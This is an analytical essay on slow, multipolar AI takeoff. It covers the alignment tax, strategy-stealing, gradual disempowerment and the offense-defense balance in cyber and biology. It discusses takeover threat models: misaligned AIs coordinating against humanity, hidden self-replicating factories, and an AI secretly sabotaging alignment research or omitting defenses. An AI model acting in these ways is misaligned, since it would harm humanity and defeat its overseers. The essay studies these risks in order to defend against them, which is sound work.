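In a slow takeoff with many developers, nearly all of them have to accept the extra expense and delay of making each new generation of AI safe. Developers have their own reasons to accept a small burden. They want their products to stay under control, and they worry about lawsuits, their reputation and losing employees. If safety adds 1% to the cost of training, most might accept it without much argument, but few would volunteer to spend ten times as much on computing and two more years on testing.

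A slow takeoff may also make developers less willing to accept the tax, because it gives small laboratories time to become huge companies. Founders who worry about AI might accept a 10% tax that managers at a huge company would fight. But a slow takeoff also gives governments time to make the tax compulsory. A company can accept a compulsory tax more easily than a voluntary one, because the tax applies to its competitors too.

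### Aligned systems must be competitive

Some developers will probably fail to align their systems or won't try. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) asks what would happen if misaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources, and humans controlled the other 99%. He discusses Jessica Taylor's argument, which divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with an equal share. Humans would then keep 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

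The argument depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. For any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources must have an equivalent one. "Stealing" here means copying. If a misaligned AI can get rich by founding companies, an aligned AI can found similar companies and put the money in its owners' account. Christiano wants the influence to be flexible, so that people can decide what to use it for later, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

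The most important exception is failure to solve alignment, since people cannot copy a strategy that begins with building a very capable AI if no such AI will work for them. A high alignment tax causes a milder version of this problem. If misaligned systems started with 1% of resources and tripled them every year, while aligned systems started with 99% and only doubled theirs, the misaligned systems would overtake the aligned ones in a little over eleven years, and a slow takeoff could last that long.

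Christiano lists ten other exceptions. Several of them come from the fact that an aligned AI has people to look after:

- An AI that cares nothing for people can threaten to release a plague or destroy the ecosystems they live on. People may have no equally good threat to make in return, although machines depend on fragile infrastructure of their own.
- If an AI's goal is to do what its owner wants, a rival can defeat it by manipulating the owner. People could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but most would hate to live that way.
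- People want things besides influence over the distant future. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to it and the misaligned AI devotes everything, the AI's share of the influence rises from 1% to about 9%.

Other exceptions concern bargaining. A minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and a majority that wants the world to survive could not credibly make the same threat. Misaligned systems with simple, explicit goals might also find it easy to merge their efforts, while 99 groups of people argued about who should run theirs. Christiano thinks people have fairly good remedies for this coordination problem, such as dividing the proceeds of a joint project and deciding later how to use them. He has no firm view on how serious the threats are.

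He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a starting point. He also notes that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's bad behaviour, because the majority can often just stop it.

In an exchange below Christiano's essay, Wei Dai was less comfortable with the assumption. An AI that respects its user's wishes may also respect the user's mistakes, including the common one of rejecting a complicated strategy because they don't understand it well enough. An AI that overrode its user would compete better but would be harder to correct. Christiano answered that the user could give an instruction like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and leave the AI to work out how. That answer seems right, but it requires better alignment because people would have to trust an AI with decisions they can't follow.

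Another commenter wondered how people would come to hold 99% of the resources to begin with. In the scenarios that usually cause concern, developers deploy misaligned systems without having solved alignment, and those systems then get most of the resources. The commenter thought the 99% might arise in a gradual, multipolar takeoff if developers had mostly solved alignment and a few misaligned systems appeared through accident or malice. The assumption therefore helps most when the first condition has already been largely met.

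If one aligned system already had a decisive strategic advantage, it would not need to be competitive. It could be slow, cautious and expensive to run, and nobody could exploit that.

### Systems must not do harm together that nobody intended

Competitive, aligned systems could still interact in ways that turn out badly. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine how 29 areas of AI research might each help or harm humanity's chances of survival. They warn that progress in any of these areas could fail to help if developers use it without enough forethought. One risk they list is that automation first causes unemployment and then gradually leads to extinction.

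Critch (2021) illustrates that kind of risk with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies start selling software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their departments, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, property and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because people are too slow. After a few years, these companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

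For a long time everyone seems to benefit. The web sells people goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to show in court that it has harmed consumers. Its companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The web gradually uses up or ruins farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

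Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to avoid losing their business, and countries with strict regulations have to relax them or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives it, and it matters little which company takes which step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

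One objection is that the production web is just an alignment failure. A firm whose AI served its shareholders would not use up the air they breathe. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody fully understands, so their AI is misaligned in the ordinary sense. Better alignment of each system would prevent much of the disaster.

Aligning each AI with its owner would not prevent all of this harm. Suppose 100 owners each have a perfectly aligned AI, and each can take an action that earns its owner 2 but does 100 units of damage, spread equally over all of them. Each owner gains 2 and loses 1 by acting, whatever the others do, so an AI that serves only its owner's interests will recommend it. When all 100 act, each owner gains 2 and loses 100. Pollution and overfishing work the same way, and people usually deal with them through laws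 and agreements. Aligned AI might make agreements easier to negotiate and check, but reaching them is still a separate task from aligning any one system. Critch regards work on individual systems and work on the pressures between them as complementary, and says both are arguably necessary.

War is another example. In Critch's "flash war", two hostile countries use AI to detect attacks and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. Having people make the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, and so would a less hostile relationship in which neither side relied on threats of annihilation.

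Critch argues that these dangers can arise at any takeoff speed, and another version of the production web develops in about two years. A slower war would at least leave time for someone to propose peace, but this condition still depends more on the number of actors than on how quickly AI improves. A single aligned winner would bear all the damage from its own actions and have no equal to threaten.

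### People must keep their influence when nobody needs their work

The production web ends in extinction, but people could lose control of their future well before that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. The paper uses "alignment" broadly, to cover institutions as well as AI systems, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want.

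People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions can't function without them. Wages have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms try to please consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because firms need workers. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, firms no longer have to pay people, and people have less to spend.

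Something similar could happen to governments. A state funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens even less, especially if AI had also replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse its orders.

This can happen without a sudden jump in ability or an AI that wants power. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in every important role fears falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have less and less say in what happens, and a more extreme one, in which AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford what they need to survive.

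Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one. Citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. They would need the government to keep acting in their interest after losing one of its main reasons to do so.

A single aligned winner could avoid this if it answered to the whole population. It could guarantee everyone an income and a vote whether or not their work was useful, and no rival would punish it for the expense. If it answered to a handful of people, everyone else would lose their influence at once instead of gradually. This condition therefore still matters with a single winner, but meeting it depends on who commands the winning system.

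#### Do the owners lose control too?

The strongest published reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which accepts that wages will disappear but argues that, unless AI systems own property, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Aligned AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to subsistence because it would be so easy to make more AI systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. AI might produce most of the culture, but people with money would still choose what to consume.

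According to the reply, it is especially hard to see how the people at the top could lose control. In its scenario, dozens of people run the leading governments and AI companies, all with truthful, superintelligent advisers who would warn them of what was coming. They would have strong reasons to cooperate and be few enough to do so. The essay estimates that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It expects gradual disempowerment to be visible as it happens, so people could postpone much of the work until they understood the problem better and had more capable AI to help.

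This is a good argument against the claim that everyone will lose power, but a weak one against the claim that most people will. The essay concedes that only a small fraction of people might own the capital. Someone who has no capital and can't sell their labour would lose most of their economic influence even if the owners kept theirs. But the remedy would be different if a few people remained in charge, because the distribution of wealth and political power would matter more than the drift of institutions away from human control.

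In the discussion below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit answered that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so relying on them would make the state even more important. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit also expects the AI systems that run institutions to serve those institutions rather than the people who nominally head them. Another commenter pointed out that English kings could see they were losing power. Charles I fought his parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid his fate. This history supports Kulveit's point that people can keep formal power without real control, but it also suggests that they may notice the loss and fight it.

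*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, by a co-author of the original paper, argues that giving everyone a personal AI to represent their interests would help a little, but that corporations and governments would have better ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal AI is less likely to outwit a system on which a company has spent far more. A company's AI systems could also share plans freely, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who disagree with each other. The essay concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to protecting their power.

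One commenter replied that personal AI systems might coordinate much better than people do now. Nobody has much evidence about this. The essay mentions that researchers tried to study bargaining between AI systems of different strengths but had to cut the project back to almost nothing for lack of money.

#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for leaving out resistance. Both include many feedback loops, but only ones that make matters worse. People have organized against technologies they disliked, and their beliefs about the future have changed what happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Beliefs about AI could likewise produce political movements and new laws long before machines replace most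 workers.

The charge is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI could make it easier for states to prevent protests. These are reasons to think resistance might fail, but they give no estimate of how often it would. Jedlička's point is still a reason to think a smooth loss of human power is less likely.

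Resistance to AI might protect people's influence, but it does not make the outcome safe and might make conflict more likely. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very advanced AI to cause a "social singularity", an abrupt social change that might include major conflict. AI development could also shift from countries where opposition is strong to countries where it is weak.

### What a slow takeoff makes easier

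More conditions must be met in a slow takeoff, but the extra time can make each one easier to meet, so a slow takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous than a fast one. Developers can test their alignment methods on weaker systems, see which ones fail and try again. Minor accidents are more likely to come before major ones, and they may frighten customers and governments into demanding safer products. Companies that expect this have some reason to be careful beforehand.

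More people will also work on the problem once AI is obviously important, and much of the help could come from AI itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines millions of AI researchers, thinking over a hundred times faster than people, working on alignment for years while society changes around them. Each generation of AI could improve the next if the early systems are aligned well enough to do honest work. But the extra years might help little if those systems secretly sabotage the research or care only about appearing to succeed.

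Suppose alignment has a 0.2 chance of success in a fast takeoff and a 0.7 chance in a slow one, but a slow takeoff also requires four other conditions, each with a 0.9 chance of being met. Leaving out war and the question of who commands the systems, the fast takeoff goes well with probability 0.2 and the slow one with probability 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.46, even though the slow one must meet five conditions instead of one. This calculation treats the conditions as independent, but they aren't. For instance, cheaper safety methods would make developers less tempted to cut corners and would also make aligned systems more competitive.

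More time helps with some conditions more than others. A second attempt is very useful when the first failed for technical reasons. It is less useful against competition, because the pressure to cut costs and replace workers will still be there the next year and may be stronger. Even well-known technical faults can stay unsolved for a long time. Once researchers have a good method, developers and regulators still have to agree that it is good and start using it, which can take years. Even a ten-year takeoff, which most people would call slow, could be too short for that. If each of the four added conditions had only a 0.7 chance of being met, the probability that the slow takeoff goes well would be about 0.17, slightly lower than for the fast one.

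## Can many aligned AI systems protect the world from a few that are not?

If many developers build powerful AI, some will probably get alignment wrong, and some people will give harmful orders to systems that obey them. The other developers' systems may be able to limit the damage. That depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to cause harm compared with preventing it, given each side's resources.

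The balance between offense and defense hardly matters if a single winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, because an aligned winner can stop any attacker and nobody can defend against a misaligned one. Once several actors hold powerful AI, safety also requires a favorable balance. Better alignment methods reduce the number of dangerous systems, but they don't determine how much damage the remaining ones can do. For example, if one system in a hundred is misaligned and can release a plague nobody knows how to treat, the other ninety-nine offer little protection.

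### Ten developers instead of one

Economists distinguish between weakest-link public goods, which depend on the weakest contributor, and best-shot public goods, which depend on the best one. A sea wall is a weakest-link good if each family maintains the stretch beside its own land, because water comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others are. The search for a vaccine is a best-shot good, because one success can protect everyone even if every other attempt fails.

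Safety from misaligned AI could require every developer to build an aligned system, or only one. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 0.9 chance of success. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, all ten must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If one aligned system can protect everyone, the world is safe unless all ten fail, and the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

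The truth is probably somewhere in between, with the aligned systems able to contain a few misaligned ones. This table gives the chance that the world is safe with ten developers, for different chances that each one succeeds at alignment:

| Misaligned systems the others can contain | 0.9 each | 0.8 each | 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| One | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
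| Three | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

With a single developer, the chance of safety is that developer's chance of aligning its AI, which is 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5 in these cases. When each developer has a 0.9 chance, ten are safer than one if the others can contain two failures, but not if they can contain only one. When alignment is harder, the others must be able to contain more failures for ten to be safer than one. Containing two is enough only if each developer's chance is above about 0.87. These figures assume that failures are independent, which favors the ten, since developers who use similar methods may fail together.

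In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. If only a tenth of AI systems turned out to be aligned, they reason, a single superintelligence would have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would almost certainly be aligned, and people could use them as advocates or join coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

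The law of large numbers makes the aligned share of a large population of AI systems predictable, but that share may still be too small to protect the world. Suppose there are 100 developers, each with a 0.9 chance of building an aligned system. If the aligned systems can contain 20 misaligned ones, the world is almost certainly safe. If they can contain only five, the chance of safety is about 6%. Adding developers reduces the role of chance, so safety depends almost entirely on whether the aligned share is above or below what defense requires. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, each aligned system would have to hold off nine misaligned ones, which is close to the best-shot case.

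They also accept that a long war between AI systems could kill human bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, they say, gambling on one system might be safer. Their preference for many systems therefore depends as much on the offense-defense balance as on alignment.

### What happens when both sides get stronger

AI will strengthen defenders as well as attackers. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that these effects may not cancel out, even if both sides' resources grow in exact proportion.

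The balance between attack and defense can shift when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, while a wall along the whole border costs only twice as much and may stop them. Military analysts often express the balance as a ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defense. A fixed ratio misses this shift because it implies that doubling both budgets doesn't change the outcome.

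Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. A system has N flaws, and attacker and defender search for them at random, each finding one flaw per unit of effort. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. If the attacker makes an effort of A and the defender an effort of D, the expected number of usable flaws is

S = A × (N − D)/N

until one side has found everything. Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides make equal efforts. When each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. The figure peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, then falls back to 0.9 at nine and to zero at ten. Growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

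A defender who puts in far more effort than the attacker can still leave the attacker with usable flaws, and one may be enough for an attack. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the defender puts in ten times the attacker's effort, the attacker still has 25 usable flaws when the defender has found 500, and nine when the defender has found 900.

The same pattern should appear wherever the defender can fully protect any one point, eventually has the resources to protect every point, and faces an attacker who needs a gap to succeed but only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that ground invasions fit this description and that missile attacks on a ship probably don't, because interceptors get in each other's way and can't form a solid wall. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, and the defender fires one at each, then ten missiles produce about one hit and a thousand produce about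 a hundred. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors therefore helps the attacker at any scale. Defensive drones might do better, because they can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work.

In the software model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice users may take months to install a patch. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, although AI makes it easier to write more code. However, two sides using similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender by leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about.

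The dangerous period in a slow takeoff is the middle, when tools for finding flaws might improve for years before defenders have found most of the flaws in the systems people depend on. A faster takeoff might shorten this period if defenders could install fixes as fast as AI produced them.

### Who gets a dangerous capability first

The biggest developers usually reach a new capability before anyone else, so a well-intentioned leader could prepare defenses before attackers were ready. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this pattern by noting that better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of training an AI model to a given standard. For example, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

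As costs fall, more people can build what only the leaders could build before. The leaders can also do more with the same money, so they reach the next capability while others are still catching up with the last one. A large company will therefore probably be the first to have a system that can find serious flaws in software, followed by a medium-sized one and eventually almost anyone. In the meantime, the large company could find and fix flaws before weaker systems can exploit them.

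Several things can shorten this interval. A developer may publish its model's parameters, which it can't undo, or spies may steal them. The best models with downloadable parameters now trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Leaders also lose their advantage in tasks where performance has a ceiling, because they can't get much better while others catch up. They would still have more computing power to run their systems, but that may not be enough where attack is easier than defense.

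Some dangerous capabilities may not need much computing power, so the largest developers wouldn't necessarily get them first. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. They also doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

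The risk in the ten-developer model grows as more developers become able to build advanced AI. If ten developers become a hundred, each with a 0.9 chance of aligning its system, the expected number of misaligned systems rises from one to ten. The leaders then have to contain more systems at once, although each newcomer may be further behind the frontier.

### The case that attackers will win

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd assumes that developers mostly succeed at alignment and still expects disaster. He thinks they will build systems that follow orders, partly because people who run AI projects enjoy power. In a slow takeoff, the first such system will be too weak to stop everyone else cleanly. Its owners could hack rival projects and set up elaborate monitoring, but the attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, and they might not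 dare to try. More and more people would then control AI systems that can improve themselves.

Eventually, one of these people could tell their AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd imagines the AI building factories that copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and using them to develop new weapons until one will work. Whoever attacks first probably wins, and the most ruthless have the advantage because they don't care what they destroy. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Each might prefer that nobody attack, but none can risk being attacked first.

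The danger grows with the number of owners. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of ordering such an attack in any year. With nine owners, the number of countries with nuclear weapons, the risk is just under 1% a year, or about 36% over fifty years. With a thousand owners, the risk is about 63% in the first year. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely unless they found better ways to cooperate. After discussing the essay with readers, he hoped the first governments to get such AI would impose a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. He also came to think they would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

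Herd's alarm, unlike Byrnes's, doesn't depend on misaligned AI. Herd says in a footnote that Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) comes to much the same view. Byrnes concentrated on a misaligned system that attacks ruthlessly, perhaps by setting off a full nuclear exchange, before society has strengthened its networks. Herd considers this less likely because he expects AI to follow instructions fairly well.

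Eli Tyre explains in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that a good average level of defense might not help, because the attacker picks the technology. Defenders should expect to face the one they are worst at defending against. Tyre accepts that a dangerous technology gives less reason for a pre-emptive strike if defending against it is about as easy as attacking with it, which might turn out to be true of nanotechnology. But in that case, an unaligned superintelligence would choose a different technology.

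### The case that defenders can keep up

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has more than 50 nuclear weapons by the estimates he cites. With those weapons it might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state because other countries are much stronger. Barak argues that the harm a hostile AI can do likewise depends on its power relative to other systems, and he sees no fixed level of intelligence at which one such system means doom.

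Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it between attack, defense and ordinary business. Societies already keep order by spending more on police and armies than criminals and terrorists spend on crime. If AI multiplies the power of both sides, the defenders should be able to keep their advantage. AI may help one side more than the other, but Barak thinks this difference has limits. He also thinks that very large attacks are disproportionately hard. For example, killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

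Barak also thinks detecting dangerous activity is more important than refusing to help with it. A person trying to get forbidden advice from an AI has to succeed only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. If each of 500 suspicious requests had just a 1% chance of being noticed, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed would be less than 1%. Monitoring won't help against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

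Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more practical case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He criticizes a version of the AI 2027 scenario in which an AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. In that version, AI is curing cancer and ageing by then, yet almost nobody has used the new technology to protect themselves. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

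Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these measures would cut the spread by a factor of 18, which he says is enough to stop even measles from spreading. Constant genetic testing of the environment would make it hard to infect the world unnoticed. He doesn't expect people to come through a biological attack unharmed, but an AI that is already doing well might not attack if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail.

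He expects defenders to win eventually in software, because developers with good AI tools could find all the important flaws before releasing their code. He wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, to protect them from manipulation. He concedes it would be very hard to give such tools to everyone quickly, and suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make crucial decisions.

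Supporters of this approach, known as defensive acceleration, want to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, instead of trusting one leading AI to protect everybody. Buterin's slogan is to "armor the sheep" more and hunt down the wolves less. He worries that a powerful AI could take over a central security system and use it to attack, but thinks it couldn't do much harm with an air filter.

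### Can an attacker pull ahead unnoticed?

Even the optimists think some attackers would be too strong for defenders to beat. Barak agrees that a lone superintelligence would doom humanity if it wanted to, and Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. Herd, one of the pessimists, thinks a few powers could keep each other in check for a time. The two sides disagree about whether an attacker that starts level with or behind the others can get far ahead before anyone responds.

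Barak's comparison with police and criminals assumes that the balance of power changes slowly enough for defenders to notice. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, their relative power stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead widens. In the worst case, someone makes a sudden discovery and uses it to make all the other discoveries first.

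Herd's hidden factories could also upset the balance. Suppose an attacker starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources, and the defenders double theirs every year. If the hidden factories double every month, the attacker catches up in about eleven months. If they double every six months, catching up takes about ten years, and hiding an industry for that long would be far harder. The outcome therefore depends largely on how quickly machines can build more machines, and on how easily defenders can detect them from their heat, transport and purchases of materials.

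Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple rule for when a head start matters. An attacker needs some time, AT, to prepare an attack. The defender begins later, after a lag of LT, and needs a time of DT to prepare. The attack succeeds if

AT < LT + DT.

If a defender starts six months after an attacker and needs a year to build its defense, it will be ready in time for an attack that takes two years to prepare. If the attack takes only three months, the defender will lose before it starts.

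The forecasters Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about almost exactly this case in the discussion below Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, fears that aligned systems six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years. They may agree on how far behind the defenders would be but disagree on how long an attack would take. Davidson's reply is less reassuring if the attacker can use existing weapons and networks, as in Byrnes's nuclear case.

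Kokotajlo thinks that even a close race would not be enough, because at least one of the leading systems must also be aligned. He expects the alignment tax to put careful companies more than three months behind. Alignment methods that slow developers less would improve defense by producing more aligned systems and keeping them closer to the front. If none of the leading systems is aligned, having several of them may not help much. Lukas Finnveden argues in the same discussion that misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter suggests that one of them might prefer to side with people in return for 80% of everything. But people would have no way to check its promises or enforce the deal.

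Abram Demski, another commenter, points out that people would need AI to develop most of Buterin's defenses. A misaligned AI could leave out the parts that threatened its plans, or do them badly. Davidson thinks developers might catch it by asking both the AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea, developers would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubts that suspicion would be enough. He says AI companies today could do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power in their own hands, yet their failure to do so hasn't convinced the public that they are acting in bad faith. A future company's employees might find it just as hard to agree that their AI was holding back.

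Both sides give plausible accounts of how a misaligned system could carry out a successful attack, but neither has much evidence about how quickly this would happen. The optimists' premise seems more likely to hold in a slow takeoff where several developers are close together and can see each other's work clearly. It is weakest where an attacker can prepare in secret with few resources. How easily an attacker can do this varies by field. Computer security and biology are the two fields where AI has already changed what attackers and defenders can do.

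### Computer security in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Pilz and colleagues had predicted this spread of capabilities.

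The centre found familiar kinds of attack rather than new ones, but they were faster, cheaper and more persistent. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Defenders already knew what to do but had not done it everywhere. In the software model, this corresponds to finding flaws and leaving them open. Better AI for finding flaws would not have solved that problem, but AI that installed and tested the fixes might have.

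A month earlier, Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Its Claude model had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing flaws it found. A computer can check each proof line by line. Such proofs used to take so long that people wrote them only for a few critical programs. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

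A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, so it moves software towards the stage where more effort favours the defender. That makes Buterin's prediction more credible than when he wrote it. But each proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify. For example, one proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't cover longer inputs or a clerk who gives away a password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software in use, and old equipment in hospitals and power stations may run unproved code for decades.

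Together, the reports suggest that in software, attackers gain in the short run but defenders could win in the long run. Whether we survive the short run depends on how much damage an attack can do before organizations catch up. The rise in ordinary attacks so far is weak evidence about a superintelligent attacker, who would not be limited to familiar methods.

### Biology is harder to defend

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, is less reassuring about biology. It says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies no longer had good evidence that their models were safe in this respect, although the tests did not prove that the models would provide such help.

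Defense is slower in biology than in software because new vaccines need trials and factories, and air filters need people to install them. Defenders also have to protect human bodies, while a hostile AI doesn't have one. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to the claim that the balance rarely shifts, gives the crude example of an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would have to spend huge amounts on sealed buildings to survive, and the AI would need no such protection. States that adopt a terrible weapon usually have to worry that others will copy it and use it against them, but an AI might have no reason to fear an unbreathable atmosphere.

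Defenders against disease don't have to protect everybody, because an outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. For a disease that would normally pass from each person to three others, cutting transmission by slightly more than two-thirds is enough. Buterin's filters and tests could therefore help long before everyone had them. They would do less against poisons and other agents that don't need to spread from person to person. Buterin sets aside "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which he thinks could be dangerous but would not bring a sudden, complete victory.

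His measures are mostly proposals, whereas AI is already helping to write security proofs for working software. On present evidence, biology looks like the field where a few misaligned or malicious actors could do the most harm before anyone could stop them. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also rates attack as strongly dominant in biology, though it calls its ratings speculative.

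### One open domain can be enough

The "single domain theorem" in that post is that attackers break the whole defense if they can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This follows directly from the meaning of "sufficient", but it matters for deciding where to spend money. If defenders have a 0.9 chance of stopping an attack on computer networks and a 0.5 chance of stopping a biological one, a clever attacker will choose the biological attack. Raising the first figure to 0.99 would not reduce that attacker's chance of success.

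Other attackers are less flexible. Most criminals use the methods they know, and an AI that escapes control by accident may have only one kind of opportunity. If half of all attackers specialize in networks and half in biology, the improvement raises the chance of stopping the next attack from 0.70 to about 0.75. Better computer security is therefore worth having against ordinary misuse, even though a superintelligence could avoid it by attacking in another way.

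Cyber defense can also protect other domains. Someone planning a biological attack might need to steal a restricted model, hack a company that makes DNA or switch off the sensors that would detect an outbreak. Buterin says his proposed biological defenses work only if the attacker can't hack them all. They also require local control of physical security, so that no single AI commands every police force, and an information system open enough for people to see why they need protection.

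An attack with several steps gives defenders several chances to stop it. If each of four steps has an even chance of failing, only one attack in sixteen gets through. This is the idea behind "Swiss cheese" defenses, which stack imperfect layers so that the holes in one rarely line up with the holes in the next. Extra layers make each route safer, but defenders still have to guard every route. An attacker who can try ten separate routes, each with a one-in-sixteen chance of success, will get through at least once nearly half the time.

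Defenders must usually obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a hostile AI can break into servers, steal money and blackmail people. A security company's AI may have no right to act outside its clients' computers, and a police AI may have to wait for a crime before acting. A military AI could act abroad, but other countries might treat that as an act of war. But lawful defenders can get money, public trust and government help more easily than a fugitive AI can.

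Some critics think defensive acceleration neglects this side of the problem. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies don't necessarily have a built-in balance between offense and defense, and that people who worry about catastrophes put too much effort into protective technology and too little into institutions that build alliances, investigate threats and stop them. The British report on cyberattacks fits this criticism fairly well. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky adds that defenses don't appear just because they are possible. Nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged, although the problem was already known.

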